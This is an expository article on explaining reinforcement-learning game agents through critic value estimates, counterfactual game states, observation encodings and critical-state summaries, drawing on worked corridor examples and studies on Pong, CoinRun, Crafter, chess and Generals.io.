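# Explaining game-playing reinforcement learning agents through value estimates and counterfactual game states

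## What can a value estimate and an altered game state tell us about an agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives information about its surroundings and picks an action. The surroundings then change and sometimes return a number, the reward. Over many repetitions, a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Researchers have long used games for this because games have fixed rules and built-in scoring, and computers can run them far faster than people can play them.

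Training usually results in a neural network, a large set of numerical weights, and nobody writes down the strategy that those weights produce. The agent's score shows how well it plays, but not what it is pursuing or which features of the game it responds to.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent for Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, that completely outplays the computer-controlled enemy paddle but cannot return the ball once the researchers hide that paddle. The enemy follows the ball up and down, so their heights are almost perfectly correlated (99.6% over 100,000 frames of random play). The agent had apparently learned to infer the ball's position from the enemy's, which its score did not reveal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) gives the same diagnosis.

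Watching an agent play is also not enough to tell why it acts as it does, because different explanations can fit the same behavior. The Pong agent in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. From watching, the researchers thought that the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming high. After they examined which parts of the screen affected the network's output, the agent instead seemed to be running through a precise series of actions that wins the point almost every time because the game is deterministic.

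Many agents output both a move and an estimate of the reward still to come. Researchers can change one thing in the game, compare the estimate before and after, and check whether the agent acts differently.

### States, observations and the games

The state is the full situation of the game at one moment, whether or not the agent can see all of it. The observation is the part or encoding of the state that the agent receives as input. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a network that gives each action a probability.

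State and observation differ most clearly in games with hidden information. In the strategy game Generals.io, a player sees only the cells they own and the cells next to those, so two opponents in the same state have different observations. This limits what an altered state can reveal, because a change that never reaches the agent's input cannot change the network's output, however much it affects the game's outcome.

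The games in which researchers have tried these methods differ a good deal:

- The Atari games are short arcade games, Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders among them, and the agent's input is typically the screen image, often several recent frames at once so that movement shows.
- CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game in which the agent starts at the far left and dodges enemies and obstacles on its way to a coin, by default at the far right; as *CoinRun* (2023) specifies, the coin is the only source of reward.
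- Crafter is a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft: the agent gathers materials, makes tools, fights creatures and keeps itself fed, watered and rested, with a reward for the first time it completes each of 22 achievements.
- In chess, two players with the whole board in view try to trap each other's king.
- In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture enemy stones.
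- Sokoban is a warehouse puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can never pull them, so that one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable.
- In Generals.io, players grow armies and spread across a grid under fog of war, and the winner is whoever captures the opponent's "general", the home cell.

Reinforcement learning agents can play such games very well. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that their agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

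### The value function and the critic

An agent that cared only about the next reward would play most games badly. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. The value function gives the return to expect from a state *s* if the agent goes on playing by a policy π:

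$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2 R_3+\cdots\;\middle|\;\text{start in } s,\ \text{play by } \pi\right]$$

Here *R*₁ is the next reward, *R*₂ the one after it and so on, and 𝔼 is the average over all the ways the game might go from *s* under the policy π. A value depends on both the state and the policy, so the same chess position can be worth a lot to a player who knows how to win it and little to one who does not. Its unit depends on the game's rewards. In Generals.io, Straka and colleagues gave +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing in between. Without discounting, a value in such a game is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. A value in Crafter is closer to a count of the achievements still to come.

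The action value, Q, is the expected return if the agent takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. The value of the state, V, is the average of its action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. An action's advantage, Q minus V, measures how much better or worse that action is than the policy's usual behaviour.

Any game of interest has far too many states to compute these quantities exactly, so a network estimates them. The critic is the network, or network output, trained to approximate the value function. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, note that people often call the critic itself the value function. The distinction matters because the critic's estimates can be wrong.

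In an actor-critic method, the policy (the "actor") and the critic learn side by side. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used one, Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. The current policy plays for a fixed number of steps, usually in many copies of the game at once. For a given stretch of play, the algorithm adds the discounted rewards the agent collected to the critic's discounted estimate for the final state, then subtracts the critic's estimate for the starting state. If the result is positive, play went better than the critic predicted, and the algorithm makes the action at the start of that stretch more probable. If the result is negative, it makes that action less probable. To keep one lucky batch of games from changing the policy too much, PPO removes the incentive to push an action's probability outside a set range,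 typically 0.8 to 1.2 times its old value. The same update also reduces the critic's squared prediction error, and the process repeats with the new policy.

Once a PPO agent is trained, its policy alone chooses the moves, so deleting the critic would not change how it plays. The critic's value estimates are therefore evidence about something closely related to the policy, rather than the policy itself. How closely related they are depends partly on the agent's design. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a single network with two output heads as common, and cites an argument for separate networks because the actor and critic need different features. Other kinds of agent do use values to choose moves. Some take the action with the highest Q-value, and the best-known chess and Go programs use a value network while searching ahead.

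### A coin in a corridor

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, and the only reward in the game is a coin worth 1, which it will collect on its third step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of this state is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. A counterfactual state is a copy of this state with one feature changed and the rest held fixed as far as possible. If the coin is one step closer, the value rises to 0.9, and if the coin is behind a locked door with no key anywhere, the value falls to 0.

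Murphy works through the same sequence in a row of three squares and shows how much the values depend on the designer's choice of γ. Every square is worth 1 when γ = 1, while only the last step before the goal has any value when γ = 0. So if a critic's output rises as the agent nears the coin, that rise partly reflects the discount factor.

Suppose the critic's outputs are near 0.81, 0.9 and 0. Because the coin is visible in all three states, the differences show that the output depends on the distance and on something about the door. However, a critic that lowered its estimate for every door, locked or not, would produce the same three numbers. Giving the agent a key would control for this. If unlocking takes no extra step, the value should return to 0.81, and an observer could then say that the critic's output depends on the combination of the coin and the means of reaching it. Naderi and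 colleagues ran a test of this kind in Crafter, with a diamond for the coin and an iron pickaxe for the key. Since no trained critic matches such figures exactly, they used the rules of the game to derive an expected ordering of the altered states by value, then counted how often the critic reproduced it.

Estimates that break the pattern are more interesting. If the output stays at 0.81 with the door locked, the critic has probably learned that coins go with reward but not the rule about doors. If the output stays at 0.81 when the coin moves, the critic may not be tracking the coin at all. CoinRun provides a real example. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared a critic's average output at different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view, after training in which the coin always lay at the end. The critic gave high value to the wall at the end of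 the level instead of the coin. The policy had gone wrong differently and just moved right. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) put the coin in the middle of the level, its agent typically ran past the coin to the end. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) found signs that its CoinRun agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all.

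A surprising estimate can also be correct, because the policy itself may be odd. If the agent turns back half the time and never collects the coin when it does, the true value of the original state is 0.5 × 0.81, or about 0.41, and a critic that outputs 0.41 is accurate. To check whether the critic is mistaken, a researcher can run many rollouts, in which the agent plays on from the altered state, and average the returns. If the critic outputs 0.81 but the average return is 0, the critic is mistaken. If both are 0.41, the agent does fail to collect the coin about half the time.

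### Three questions to put to an altered state

We can ask whether altering a game state changes the agent's value estimate, its chosen action, or its later play. Even in the corridor, these questions can have different answers, though they are easy to confuse. The table assumes that the agent always takes the shortest route to the coin, which starts three steps to the agent's right.

| Alteration | Value | Next move | Later play |
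|---|---|---|---|
| Coin one step closer | Rises from 0.81 to 0.9 | Right, as before | Same route, one step shorter |
| Coin three steps to the left instead | Stays at 0.81 | Left instead of right | Opposite direction |
| Corridor forks after one step; coin in the lower branch instead of the upper | Stays at 0.81 | Right, as before | Turns down instead of up |
| Coin behind a locked door, no key | Falls to 0 | Could be anything | Could be anything |

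In the last row, when every action is worth 0, the values don't favour any of them, and the agent may well keep walking towards the door. A collapse in value with no change in behaviour would therefore not be a contradiction.

The three questions also require different measurements. For the value, a researcher runs the critic once on each state, which takes little enough compute to do thousands of times. For the action, the researcher compares the policy's probabilities before and after the change, because a PPO agent samples its moves from those probabilities and two samples can differ by chance. An edited screenshot is enough for both measurements. Studying later play requires rollouts, which can't start from a screenshot because the game has to resume from the altered state.

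Much of the early work on counterfactuals for game-playing agents explained only individual actions, for instance by generating Atari screens on which the agent would pick a different move. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) argue that this is too narrow, because a single action is often part of a longer plan. In their example, an agent on a grid must pick up a coloured key and open the lock of the same colour. It might move right because of the blue key it picked up earlier, the blue lock it has yet to reach, or a preference for a fast route over a safe one. A list of features in the current state can miss all of these reasons. They add that in chess, a user is more likely to wonder about a sequence of moves than a single move.

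Their survey raises a difficulty for all three questions, because the game may not be able to produce the altered state. Two states that differ in a single feature may be many moves apart, or the rules may make one of them impossible. Judging whether a state is realistic is also harder than it is for an image classifier, which has a fixed training set to compare against, because a reinforcement learning agent generates its own experience as it goes. In the locked-door example, if the agent has often met locked doors and has sometimes lacked the key, an output of 0.81 is good evidence that the critic has not learned the rule. If the game always provides a key first, the altered state is off-distribution, unlike anything the agent met in training, and the same 0.81 may mean very little.

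## In what form does the agent see the board, and what does that reveal?

A neural network receives numbers that its designer chose to compute from the game state, not the state itself. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this choice the observation function. If altering the state doesn't change the value estimate, either the critic has learned to ignore the alteration or the observation function left it out. Conversely, an edit to the input can fail by producing a combination of numbers that no game state would give. The encoding determines which of these mistakes is easy to make.

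### Pixels and lists of objects

An investigator can change anything in a pixel observation by painting over it. But Atari agents usually receive several frames at once, often four, so an investigator who wants to move the ball without changing its apparent speed has to redraw it in every frame. The agent has no information about what happened before the oldest frame unless its network is recurrent, meaning that it carries some numbers over from each step to the next. After an edit, those numbers still reflect the unedited game, so they may conflict with the edited screen.

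A symbolic vector replaces the picture with a list of facts, such as each object's type, position and velocity. An investigator can change a single coordinate and leave everything else unchanged. The agent has no access to anything the list omits, so if there is no entry for size, doubling an enemy's size has no effect on the agent. Inventory counts are entries of the same kind, and in Crafter they also indicate progress.

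In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) measured how much the form of such a list matters. They trained agents on 13 Atari games, then shifted the whole scene in ten of them while keeping the objects' positions relative to one another the same. The agent trained on pixels lost 88% of its score. Two agents that received object positions in fixed screen coordinates lost 44% and 50%. When given each object's position relative to the player instead, the same two designs lost 5% and about 1%.

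Those last two losses are just noise, because subtracting the player's position makes the shifted input identical to the original. Those agents did not have to learn that a shift is irrelevant. The large losses show that the other agents had tied their responses to particular places on the screen. However, relative coordinates don't show where on the screen the player is unless the list includes something that never moves. They also change what counts as a small edit, because moving the player alters the entry of every other object, while moving a coin alters only the coin's entry.

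Even the order in which objects are listed can matter. When Derstroff and colleagues shuffled the list, agents with a simple network that expects each object in a fixed slot lost 85–93% of their score, while agents with a transformer that treats the objects as an unordered set lost almost nothing. An investigator who deletes one object and lets the rest move up a slot could mistake the effect of the shift for the importance of the deleted object.

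### Boards as stacks of grids

For games on a grid, designers often represent the board as a set of spatial channels. Each channel is a grid the size of the board and holds one kind of information. Black and Darken (2024), in *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning*, used 18 channels for a simple combat simulation on hexagons. One channel marks the unit about to move, another marks its legal moves, and others hold the health of each side's units, the unit types, the terrain and the ownership of cities. The score has no location on the board, so every cell in its channel holds the same number.

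Channels let an investigator edit one location without changing the rest of the board, but several channels can describe the same unit. To remove a friendly infantry unit from this game, the investigator must clear its health, its type and the mark showing that it can still move. If it stood next to the unit about to move, the investigator must also mark its hexagon as a legal destination. Missing any of these changes gives the network a board that the game could not produce.

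Black and Darken compared the full board with a view centred on the unit about to move. The centred view is always 7×7. Its inner 5×5 cells show the surroundings exactly, and each of the 24 rim cells summarises everything farther out in one 15-degree sector. Within a sector, the contents of each channel count for less the farther away they are, and their sum is capped at 1. Under these rules, a full-strength enemy infantry unit three hexagons away is enough to reach the cap. A second one behind it in the same sector doesn't change the input, so the agent can't detect it.

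The centred view contains no information that the full board lacks, but after ten million training steps each, the agent with the centred view scored higher at every board size, from 3×3 (181 points against 32) to 12×12 (−909 against −1,307). An agent evidently does not always learn to use the information in its input. Black and Darken suspect that a constant point of view makes it easier to generalise.

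Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, had a language model rewrite the rewards, the observations or both for agents in small grid worlds. In one task, the agent had to put one object next to another, and by default it received a 7×7 view from its own position, flattened into a list of numbers. Agents with that view succeeded at most 19% of the time, even with the best new reward. Agents with the original reward and a new observation succeeded 99% of the time. The new observations often spelled out relative positions, distances and the current stage of the task. Anyone who had studied only agents with the default view might have concluded that the task was too hard for the learning algorithm. However, the language model's programs could use the simulator's full state, so part of the gain may come from information outside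 the 7×7 view rather than from better formatting.

### The 38 channels of the Generals.io agent

The Generals.io agent of Straka and colleagues combines most of these encodings. Its input has 38 channels:

| Channels | What each cell holds |
|---|---|
| 4 | Armies currently in view: all, own, enemy, neutral |
| 5 | Current status: owned by the agent, the enemy or nobody; under fog; structure under fog |
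| 5 | Permanent records: ever seen; enemy ever seen here; known generals, castles and mountains |
| 2 | Size of the enemy army last seen here, and how long ago |
| 14 | Changes in the agent's and the enemy's army here over each of the last seven turns |
| 6 | Whole-board numbers copied to every cell: the turn, the point in the 50-turn growth cycle, and both players' total land and army |
| 2 | The cell's column and row |

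Castles are cells that produce extra units for whoever holds them. The totals come from a public scoreboard, so the agent sees them despite the fog. If an investigator moves ten enemy units from one hidden cell to another, the agent's input stays the same. Adding ten hidden enemy units raises the enemy's army total by ten, and the input grid repeats that total in every cell.

The network also receives two time series, the opponent's total army and total land over the last 512 turns. Straka and colleagues included them because changes in these totals can indicate whether an opponent behind the fog is expanding or consolidating. An investigator could change the history while keeping the board fixed, for instance so that the enemy stopped taking land a hundred turns ago and has been building up an army since. The new history would still have to end at the current totals.

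This network is not recurrent, so its only memory of earlier turns is in its input, where it is unusually easy to inspect and edit. An investigator can write an army of 40 into the "last seen" channel for a hidden cell, mark the cell as one where the enemy has appeared, and set the age of the sighting, all without changing the actual game. If the value estimate falls, the critic is responding to a remembered threat. The input does not show whether a remembered army is still there, and the age channel is the only direct measure of how old the sighting is. Age is encoded as log(1 + Δ*t*)/5, where Δ*t* is the number of turns since the sighting. This value reaches 0.48 after ten turns and 0.92 after a hundred, so it changes more in the first ten turns than in the next ninety.

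The network first pads the map to 24×24 cells and cuts it into 64 patches of 3×3 cells. It converts the 342 numbers in each patch (nine cells times 38 channels) into one token, a vector that a transformer handles as a unit. Each time series also becomes a token. An additional value token starts with no information about the game and collects it from the other tokens. The network computes the value estimate from the value token alone and the move probabilities from only the board tokens.

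### A head that follows the hidden general

In each layer of a transformer, attention heads pass information between tokens. For a given token, a head assigns the other tokens weights that add up to 1 and passes on the weighted average of their contents. Straka and colleagues looked for heads whose weights a person could interpret, but mostly found none. Information was spread across the network, and many heads seemed to change function when the game changed, for example at the first contact with the enemy.

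In one of the 56 heads, unlike the others, the value token's weights on the board patches followed the likely position of the enemy general. In one game, the weights began as a broad band around the agent's starting position, which fits the rule that the generals start at least 17 steps apart. After first contact on turn 44, they covered about a third of the map, with three prominent regions. By turn 55, the weights were concentrating on one candidate position, although the agent had seen no more of the enemy. Straka and colleagues suggest that closer positions may have become less likely because an opponent starting there could already have attacked.

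They then checked 2,048 games of the agent against itself, about 1.5 million turns, comparing the patch with the highest weight to the patch that really held the general:

| Phase of the game | Peak on the general's patch | Peak within one patch | Average distance in patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before contact | 3% | 23% | 3.1 |
| After contact, general unseen | 32% | 79% | 1.1 |
| General revealed | 94% | 99% | 0.1 |
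| Uniform random guess | 1.6% | 12% | – |

The chance figures come from the 8×8 grid of patches. One patch in 64 is 1.6%. Counting itself, a patch has nine patches within one step, or fewer if it is at an edge. The average is about 7.6, which is 12% of 64.

The middle row is the main reason to call this a belief about location. No channel identifies the general's cell until the agent has seen it, so the head can't simply be copying the location from its input. Its accuracy also improves with time since contact, as evidence builds up. The 94% is much less impressive, because a permanent channel marks the cell once the agent has seen the general.

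Still, a random guess is a weak baseline. A player who knew the 17-step rule and ruled out explored cells would beat it. So might a head that pointed at the middle of whatever enemy territory the agent had found, since players expand outwards from their general. Comparing the head with simple guessers like these would show how much inference it takes to reach 32%. The head is also in the sixth of seven layers, where each patch's token has already absorbed information from other patches, so a high weight on a patch need not mean that the network is using information from that part of the board.

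Straka and colleagues state that their results do not establish a causal role for the head in the policy. Attention weights show where a token draws information from, but the rest of the network may make little use of that information. The head's connection to the moves is especially indirect in this design because the head feeds the value token, which the policy output does not read, and the board tokens could draw on the value token in only one remaining layer. A direct test would force the head to attend to a wrong patch and check whether the value estimate or the moves change.

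Other researchers train a network to output a belief, so it is clear what the numbers mean. In *InfoChess* (2026), a transformer learns to predict the square of an unseen enemy king by training on the king's true squares in 10,000 recorded games. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026) describes a model that outputs a heatmap of where the opponent is heading. Its training labels come from finished games. If the opponent reached some food, that location is the label for the moves leading up to it.

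An agent's explicit beliefs can still differ from what its policy relies on. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) presents Ataraxos, an agent for Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identities of each other's pieces. Its belief network is separate from its policy network and learns from games the finished policy played. The belief network can therefore show what a player could infer from a position, but not whether the policy network infers the same.

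### Networks that keep the layout

An internal map shows where an object is only if the map lines up with the screen. In many networks that take pixel input, it does not. Their convolutions slide a small window over the image and compute features at each stop. If the window is wider than the distance between stops, neighbouring windows overlap, and one object can appear in several of them. When researchers stretch the map to the size of the screen, the highlights end up displaced or doubled.

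Pham and Cangelosi, in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, avoid this by making the first windows tile the image without overlap. Each position in their map then corresponds to one block of 6×6 pixels. For each position *i*, the network computes a score *e*ᵢ from the features *z*ᵢ, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and multiplies the features by them:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)},\qquad z_i^{\text{masked}}=\alpha_i z_i$$

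The network applies ordinary overlapping convolutions only after this step. A version without them scored worse across 57 Atari games, while the full design did about as well as a conventional network with attention.

Unlike the Generals.io head, the mask filters all the visual information that later layers receive, so a position with a weight near zero contributes very little to the decision. The mask does not show how later layers use the positions that get through, or whether an object there makes an action more or less likely.

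Pham and Cangelosi report clear and accurate masks in all 57 games, but they judged this by eye, and they note that there is no standard measure of interpretability. A network trained on the game Krull also produced sensible-looking masks on Hero, and vice versa. They take this as a sign that the masks remain reliable on unfamiliar input, but it could equally mean that the masks highlight whatever looks like an object, whether or not it matters for the decision. The board's layout can also be preserved much deeper in a network, as in Sokoban agents whose internal channels appear to hold plans square by square.

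### Missing information and what replaces it

Sometimes a game's designer decides how much to hide from the agent. *Factoriax* (Beurskens, Tomilin and Simão, 2026) offers two observation profiles for a factory-building game in which the agent mines ore, crafts machines and connects them with conveyor belts. The "superficial" profile has three channels: the type of ground, the type of machine on it and the direction the machine faces. The "x-ray" profile has ten, adding the ore left in the ground and the items inside each machine. It also supplies 72 separate numbers, compared with 63 in the superficial profile.

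Suppose an investigator empties a distant assembler, a machine that combines two inputs into a product. This changes several entries in the agent's observation under the x-ray profile but none under the superficial profile, where an unchanged value estimate would not show whether the agent has learned that assemblers need supplies. The documentation is inconsistent about the machine directly in front of the agent. According to the main text, the superficial profile includes that machine's details, but the appendix lists them only for x-ray. An investigator would have to check the code before running the test on that machine.

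Beurskens and colleagues trained PPO agents with the superficial profile on a task that required a working factory. The agents learned to craft and place machines, reaching 17.7 of 25 achievements on average, but never connected them into even a partly working production line. The researchers attribute this to the rewards, which gave the agents too little incentive to discover the later steps. They report no x-ray agents for comparison, so the effect of hiding the machines' contents remains unknown.

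Agents can also use something else in view to make up for information they lack. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find a goal in a 13×13 grid. The agents received only an image of their immediate surroundings and kept no record of earlier images. In some runs, the researchers drew the shortest path to the goal on the floor. The agents got a reward for reaching the goal but not for following the path.

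Agents that could see the path had much less to learn. A simple agent with 16 adjustable weights per action and a visible path collected more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no path. Without a path, simple agents needed at least 256 weights per action to reach the goal. Simple agents with fewer weights also received a smaller image, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of having fewer weights from that of seeing a smaller image. The path also helped neural networks that all received the same image, but only at some network sizes.

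A path that the researchers drew records nothing the agent did, so it is closer to a signpost than to a memory. In another experiment, the agent left its own trail, which gradually faded. The training included no instruction to use the trail as a memory, but an agent with 256 weights and a trail did at least as well as a larger agent without one.

Erasing such a trail may lower the value estimate or send the agent off course even if the agent was not pursuing the trail itself. The only reward was at the goal, and the trail may have mattered because the agent had no other record of where it had been. Giving the agent a memory channel with the same information, retraining it and then erasing the trail again would help to show whether the agent was pursuing the trail or using it as a record.

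## What does a value estimate say about a game in progress, and what does it leave out?

Plotting the critic's output at every step of a game gives a curve much like the evaluation bar on a chess broadcast. A rise or fall in this curve often doesn't show whether the game is going well, because the critic estimates only the reward still to come. In the corridor with the coin, the value rises from 0.81 to 0.9 to 1 as the agent approaches, because a closer reward is discounted less. When the agent succeeds in picking up the coin, the value drops to 0 because there is nothing left to collect. In Crafter, the curve similarly tends to sink over an episode as fewer achievements remain.

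A more useful quantity is the change in value after allowing for the discount and for the reward just received:

$$\delta = R+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

Here *s*′ is the next state. In the coin example, δ is always 0 because every step went as predicted. If a critic is accurate, δ averages 0 from any state, since the estimate already includes any predictable gain. In a game with no discounting and a reward only at the end, δ at each step before the final move is the change in the curve, so an observer can read it directly from the curve.

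### Surprises and mistakes

A sudden fall in such a game can have two quite different causes, which the action value Q separates:

$$\delta=\underbrace{Q(s,a)-V(s)}_{\text{choice}}+\underbrace{R+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)}_{\text{chance}}$$

Suppose the curve of a Generals.io agent falls from 0.2 to −0.3 in one turn. This could be a surprise or a mistake, and the curve looks the same in both cases. It was a surprise if the agent made its usual attack into the fog, an action worth 0.2, and ran into a large army. The choice term is then 0 and the chance term −0.5. It was a mistake if the agent happened to sample a rare move that left its general undefended, an action worth −0.3. The choice term is then −0.5 and the chance term 0.

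A PPO critic estimates the value of a state (V) but not the value of each action in it (Q). A researcher can estimate Q by returning to the state, repeating the action many times and averaging R + γV(*s*′). But if fog hides an enemy army from the agent and every repetition starts from the true state, the army is there every time, and attacking looks like a mistake even if it was reasonable given what the agent could see. To avoid this, the researcher would have to vary the hidden part of the state across all the possibilities consistent with the agent's observations.

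The fall may also be a correction. If the position was already lost and the critic overrated it, neither the move nor bad luck caused the fall. Rollouts from the earlier state would show this. Flat stretches are also ambiguous. An agent with an estimate of −0.95 can blunder repeatedly without changing the curve much, because the estimate is already near its minimum.

The choice term, which is the action's advantage, also fails to show some blunders. If an agent always makes the same blunder in a certain position, V already includes its effect, and the term is 0.

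### Whose value is it?

In chess, researchers can measure how much a position's value depends on who plays the rest of the game. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani et al., 2026) compares two ways of recommending a move to a human. Stockfish, a very strong chess engine, picks the move that is best if perfect play follows. The paper's alternative, Valuemax, picks the move with the best expected result if the human keeps playing at their usual level.

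To get a value function for human play, they fine-tuned a chess network on 256 million positions from online games, with the players' ratings as part of its input. One output predicts the move that a player of that rating would make, and another predicts the chances of a win, draw or loss. They then took 100,000 positions at each of five rating levels, played one recommended move in each, and let the network finish the game 64 times. Valuemax did over 2% better than Stockfish for near-beginners rated 800, and about 0.3% better for players rated 2400. Stronger players make fewer errors after the recommendation, so the two values are closer together.

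In this test, the same network simulated the humans and supplied the values, which favours Valuemax. The researchers therefore also recruited 20 real players, who played 600 games against the network. Each game started just after a move by a human, Stockfish or Valuemax. Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after Valuemax moves, and at the lowest level the gap between Valuemax and Stockfish exceeded 35%. These figures don't show how often the choice of move matters in ordinary games, because the researchers had picked positions where the network predicted a gain of at least 20%. The network predicted the same gain for the strongest players, but it did not appear, so the value estimates were apparently wrong about the moves strong players would go on to make.

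Valuemax also lost its advantage when recommendations became frequent. In simulated games at a rating of 2400, it beat Stockfish only when it replaced about 5% of moves or fewer. At a rating of 800, the limit was about 50%. A player who gets constant help follows a different policy, so the value function for unaided play no longer applies.

Trained agents have the same problem. A critic that learned from self-play estimates the result against an opponent that plays like the agent, so its estimates may be too low throughout a game against a weaker opponent.

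### Finding the decisive moments

A game can last thousands of steps, and at most of them the choice of action hardly matters. Action values offer a way to pick out the rest. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, defined the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst action values:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

In their experiments, the HIGHLIGHTS program ran an agent through 50 games, kept the five states with the largest gaps, and showed each one in a clip of 40 consecutive states. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compared the best action with the average instead. They called a state critical if acting at random there would be much worse than acting well:

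$$\max_a Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a)>t$$

Here |*A*| is the number of actions and *t* is a threshold that the researcher sets. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) used the gap between the best and second-best actions. These definitions can disagree, as two invented Pac-Man states show:

| State | Values of the four moves | Best − worst | Best − average | Best − second best |
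|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ghost on one side | 50, 48, 47, −10 | 60 | 16.25 | 2 |
| Only one good way out | 50, 20, 18, 16 | 34 | 24 | 30 |

HIGHLIGHTS would rank the state with the ghost higher, even though three of the four moves are fine there and no competent agent would make the fourth. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness, which gets worse in games with many possible actions.

Even so, the clips helped people judge agents. Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, then asked 40 people to watch clips of two agents and choose the better one. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips. A second experiment, with 48 people, tested a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids showing similar scenes. This version made the hardest comparison, between the two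 weakest agents, even easier. People's confidence poorly predicted whether they had chosen correctly.

Huang and colleagues tested critical states on two driving policies with similar crash rates, one crash per 700 steps and one per 640. The weaker policy failed in some simple traffic situations. Sixty people watched ten critical states, a minute of driving, or some random states, and then said when they would take the wheel. Only those who saw the critical states were significantly more willing to take over from the weaker policy.

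### When the gap misleads

All these measures depend on the agent's own estimates. If a driving agent has not learned that running a red light is dangerous, its action values at a red light will be nearly equal, so the summary will omit the light. Viewers may not notice the omission. In another of Huang and colleagues' studies, 72 people judged Pong agents by sets of critical states, some of which contained a planted error. Trust dropped sharply when a set showed the paddle moving the wrong way, but ratings did not fall significantly when a set left out a critical state or included a needless one.

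A large gap can also mark a moment when the right move is obvious. In a small version of Pac-Man, *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that importance was highest in states right next to food, where eating is much better than turning away. A reader learns little from these states about how the agent finds its way to food.

Conversely, the gap can be small even when the choice shapes the whole game, because Q is the expected return if the agent takes one action and then goes back to following its policy. Suppose the coin is again three steps to the right but the discount factor is 0.99. Stepping left and then turning back delays the coin by two steps and lowers the value from about 0.98 to 0.96. The gap is only about 0.02, although an agent that kept going left would never get the coin.

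Value estimates can miss recurring habits for a similar reason. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a music recommender that answers 10% of requests with the same song. Each recommendation is harmless on its own, so there is no decisive moment, and only the pattern needs explaining. They propose defining such a habit as a number computed from the policy's action probabilities over a fixed set of observations, then asking what makes that number high, but they have not yet built a method to answer this.

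### Equal values, different futures

Even an accurate value may not show what an agent will do next. For example, suppose an agent is in a corridor with a coin worth 1 three steps to its right and a chest worth 2 three steps to its left. A trap in front of the chest ends the game half the time. The game also ends when the agent takes either prize, and the discount factor is 0.9.

Agent A always goes for the coin, so the value of its starting state is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. Agent B always goes for the chest, so the value of its starting state is 0.5 × 0.9² × 2 = 0.81. Both critics output the same value, even though A is certain to get its prize and B has only a 50% chance of getting one twice as large.

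Removing the chest might distinguish agent A from agent B. If agent B still walks left, its value falls to 0 while agent A's stays at 0.81. But if agent B goes for the coin whenever there is no chest, its value also stays at 0.81, and the values don't distinguish the two agents. An unchanged value can mean that a feature plays no part in the agent's plans, or that the agent has an equally good alternative.

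In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue that no method can reliably recover the expected future from a trained Q-function. Their proof uses a game with two routes from the start, each leading to a reward of 2. After training, both first moves have a Q-value of 2, so the Q-values don't show which route the agent's estimate came from. The same problem arises in any game with more than one optimal policy.

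This result is fairly narrow. Yau and colleagues are looking for the future states that went into the estimate during training, which can differ from what happens when the agent plays. Anyone who can run the agent can still watch which route it takes. Where one action is clearly best at every step, the Q-values and the rules of the game together determine that route.

Their remedy is to keep a record during training. Alongside each Q-value, the algorithm learns a "belief map" H, which holds the discounted number of future visits to every combination of state and action. Whenever the algorithm updates Q, it updates H in the same way:

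$$H(s,a)\leftarrow H(s,a)+\alpha\left[\mathbf 1_{s,a}+\gamma H(s',a^*)-H(s,a)\right]$$

Here α is the learning rate, *a*\* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state, and **1**ₛ,ₐ adds one visit to the current combination. Multiplying each entry of H by the reward for that combination and adding the results gives Q. Agents A and B have different maps but the same Q-value. For agent A, the entry for taking the coin is 0.81, and 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. For agent B, the entry for taking the chest is 0.405, and 0.405 × 2 = 0.81.

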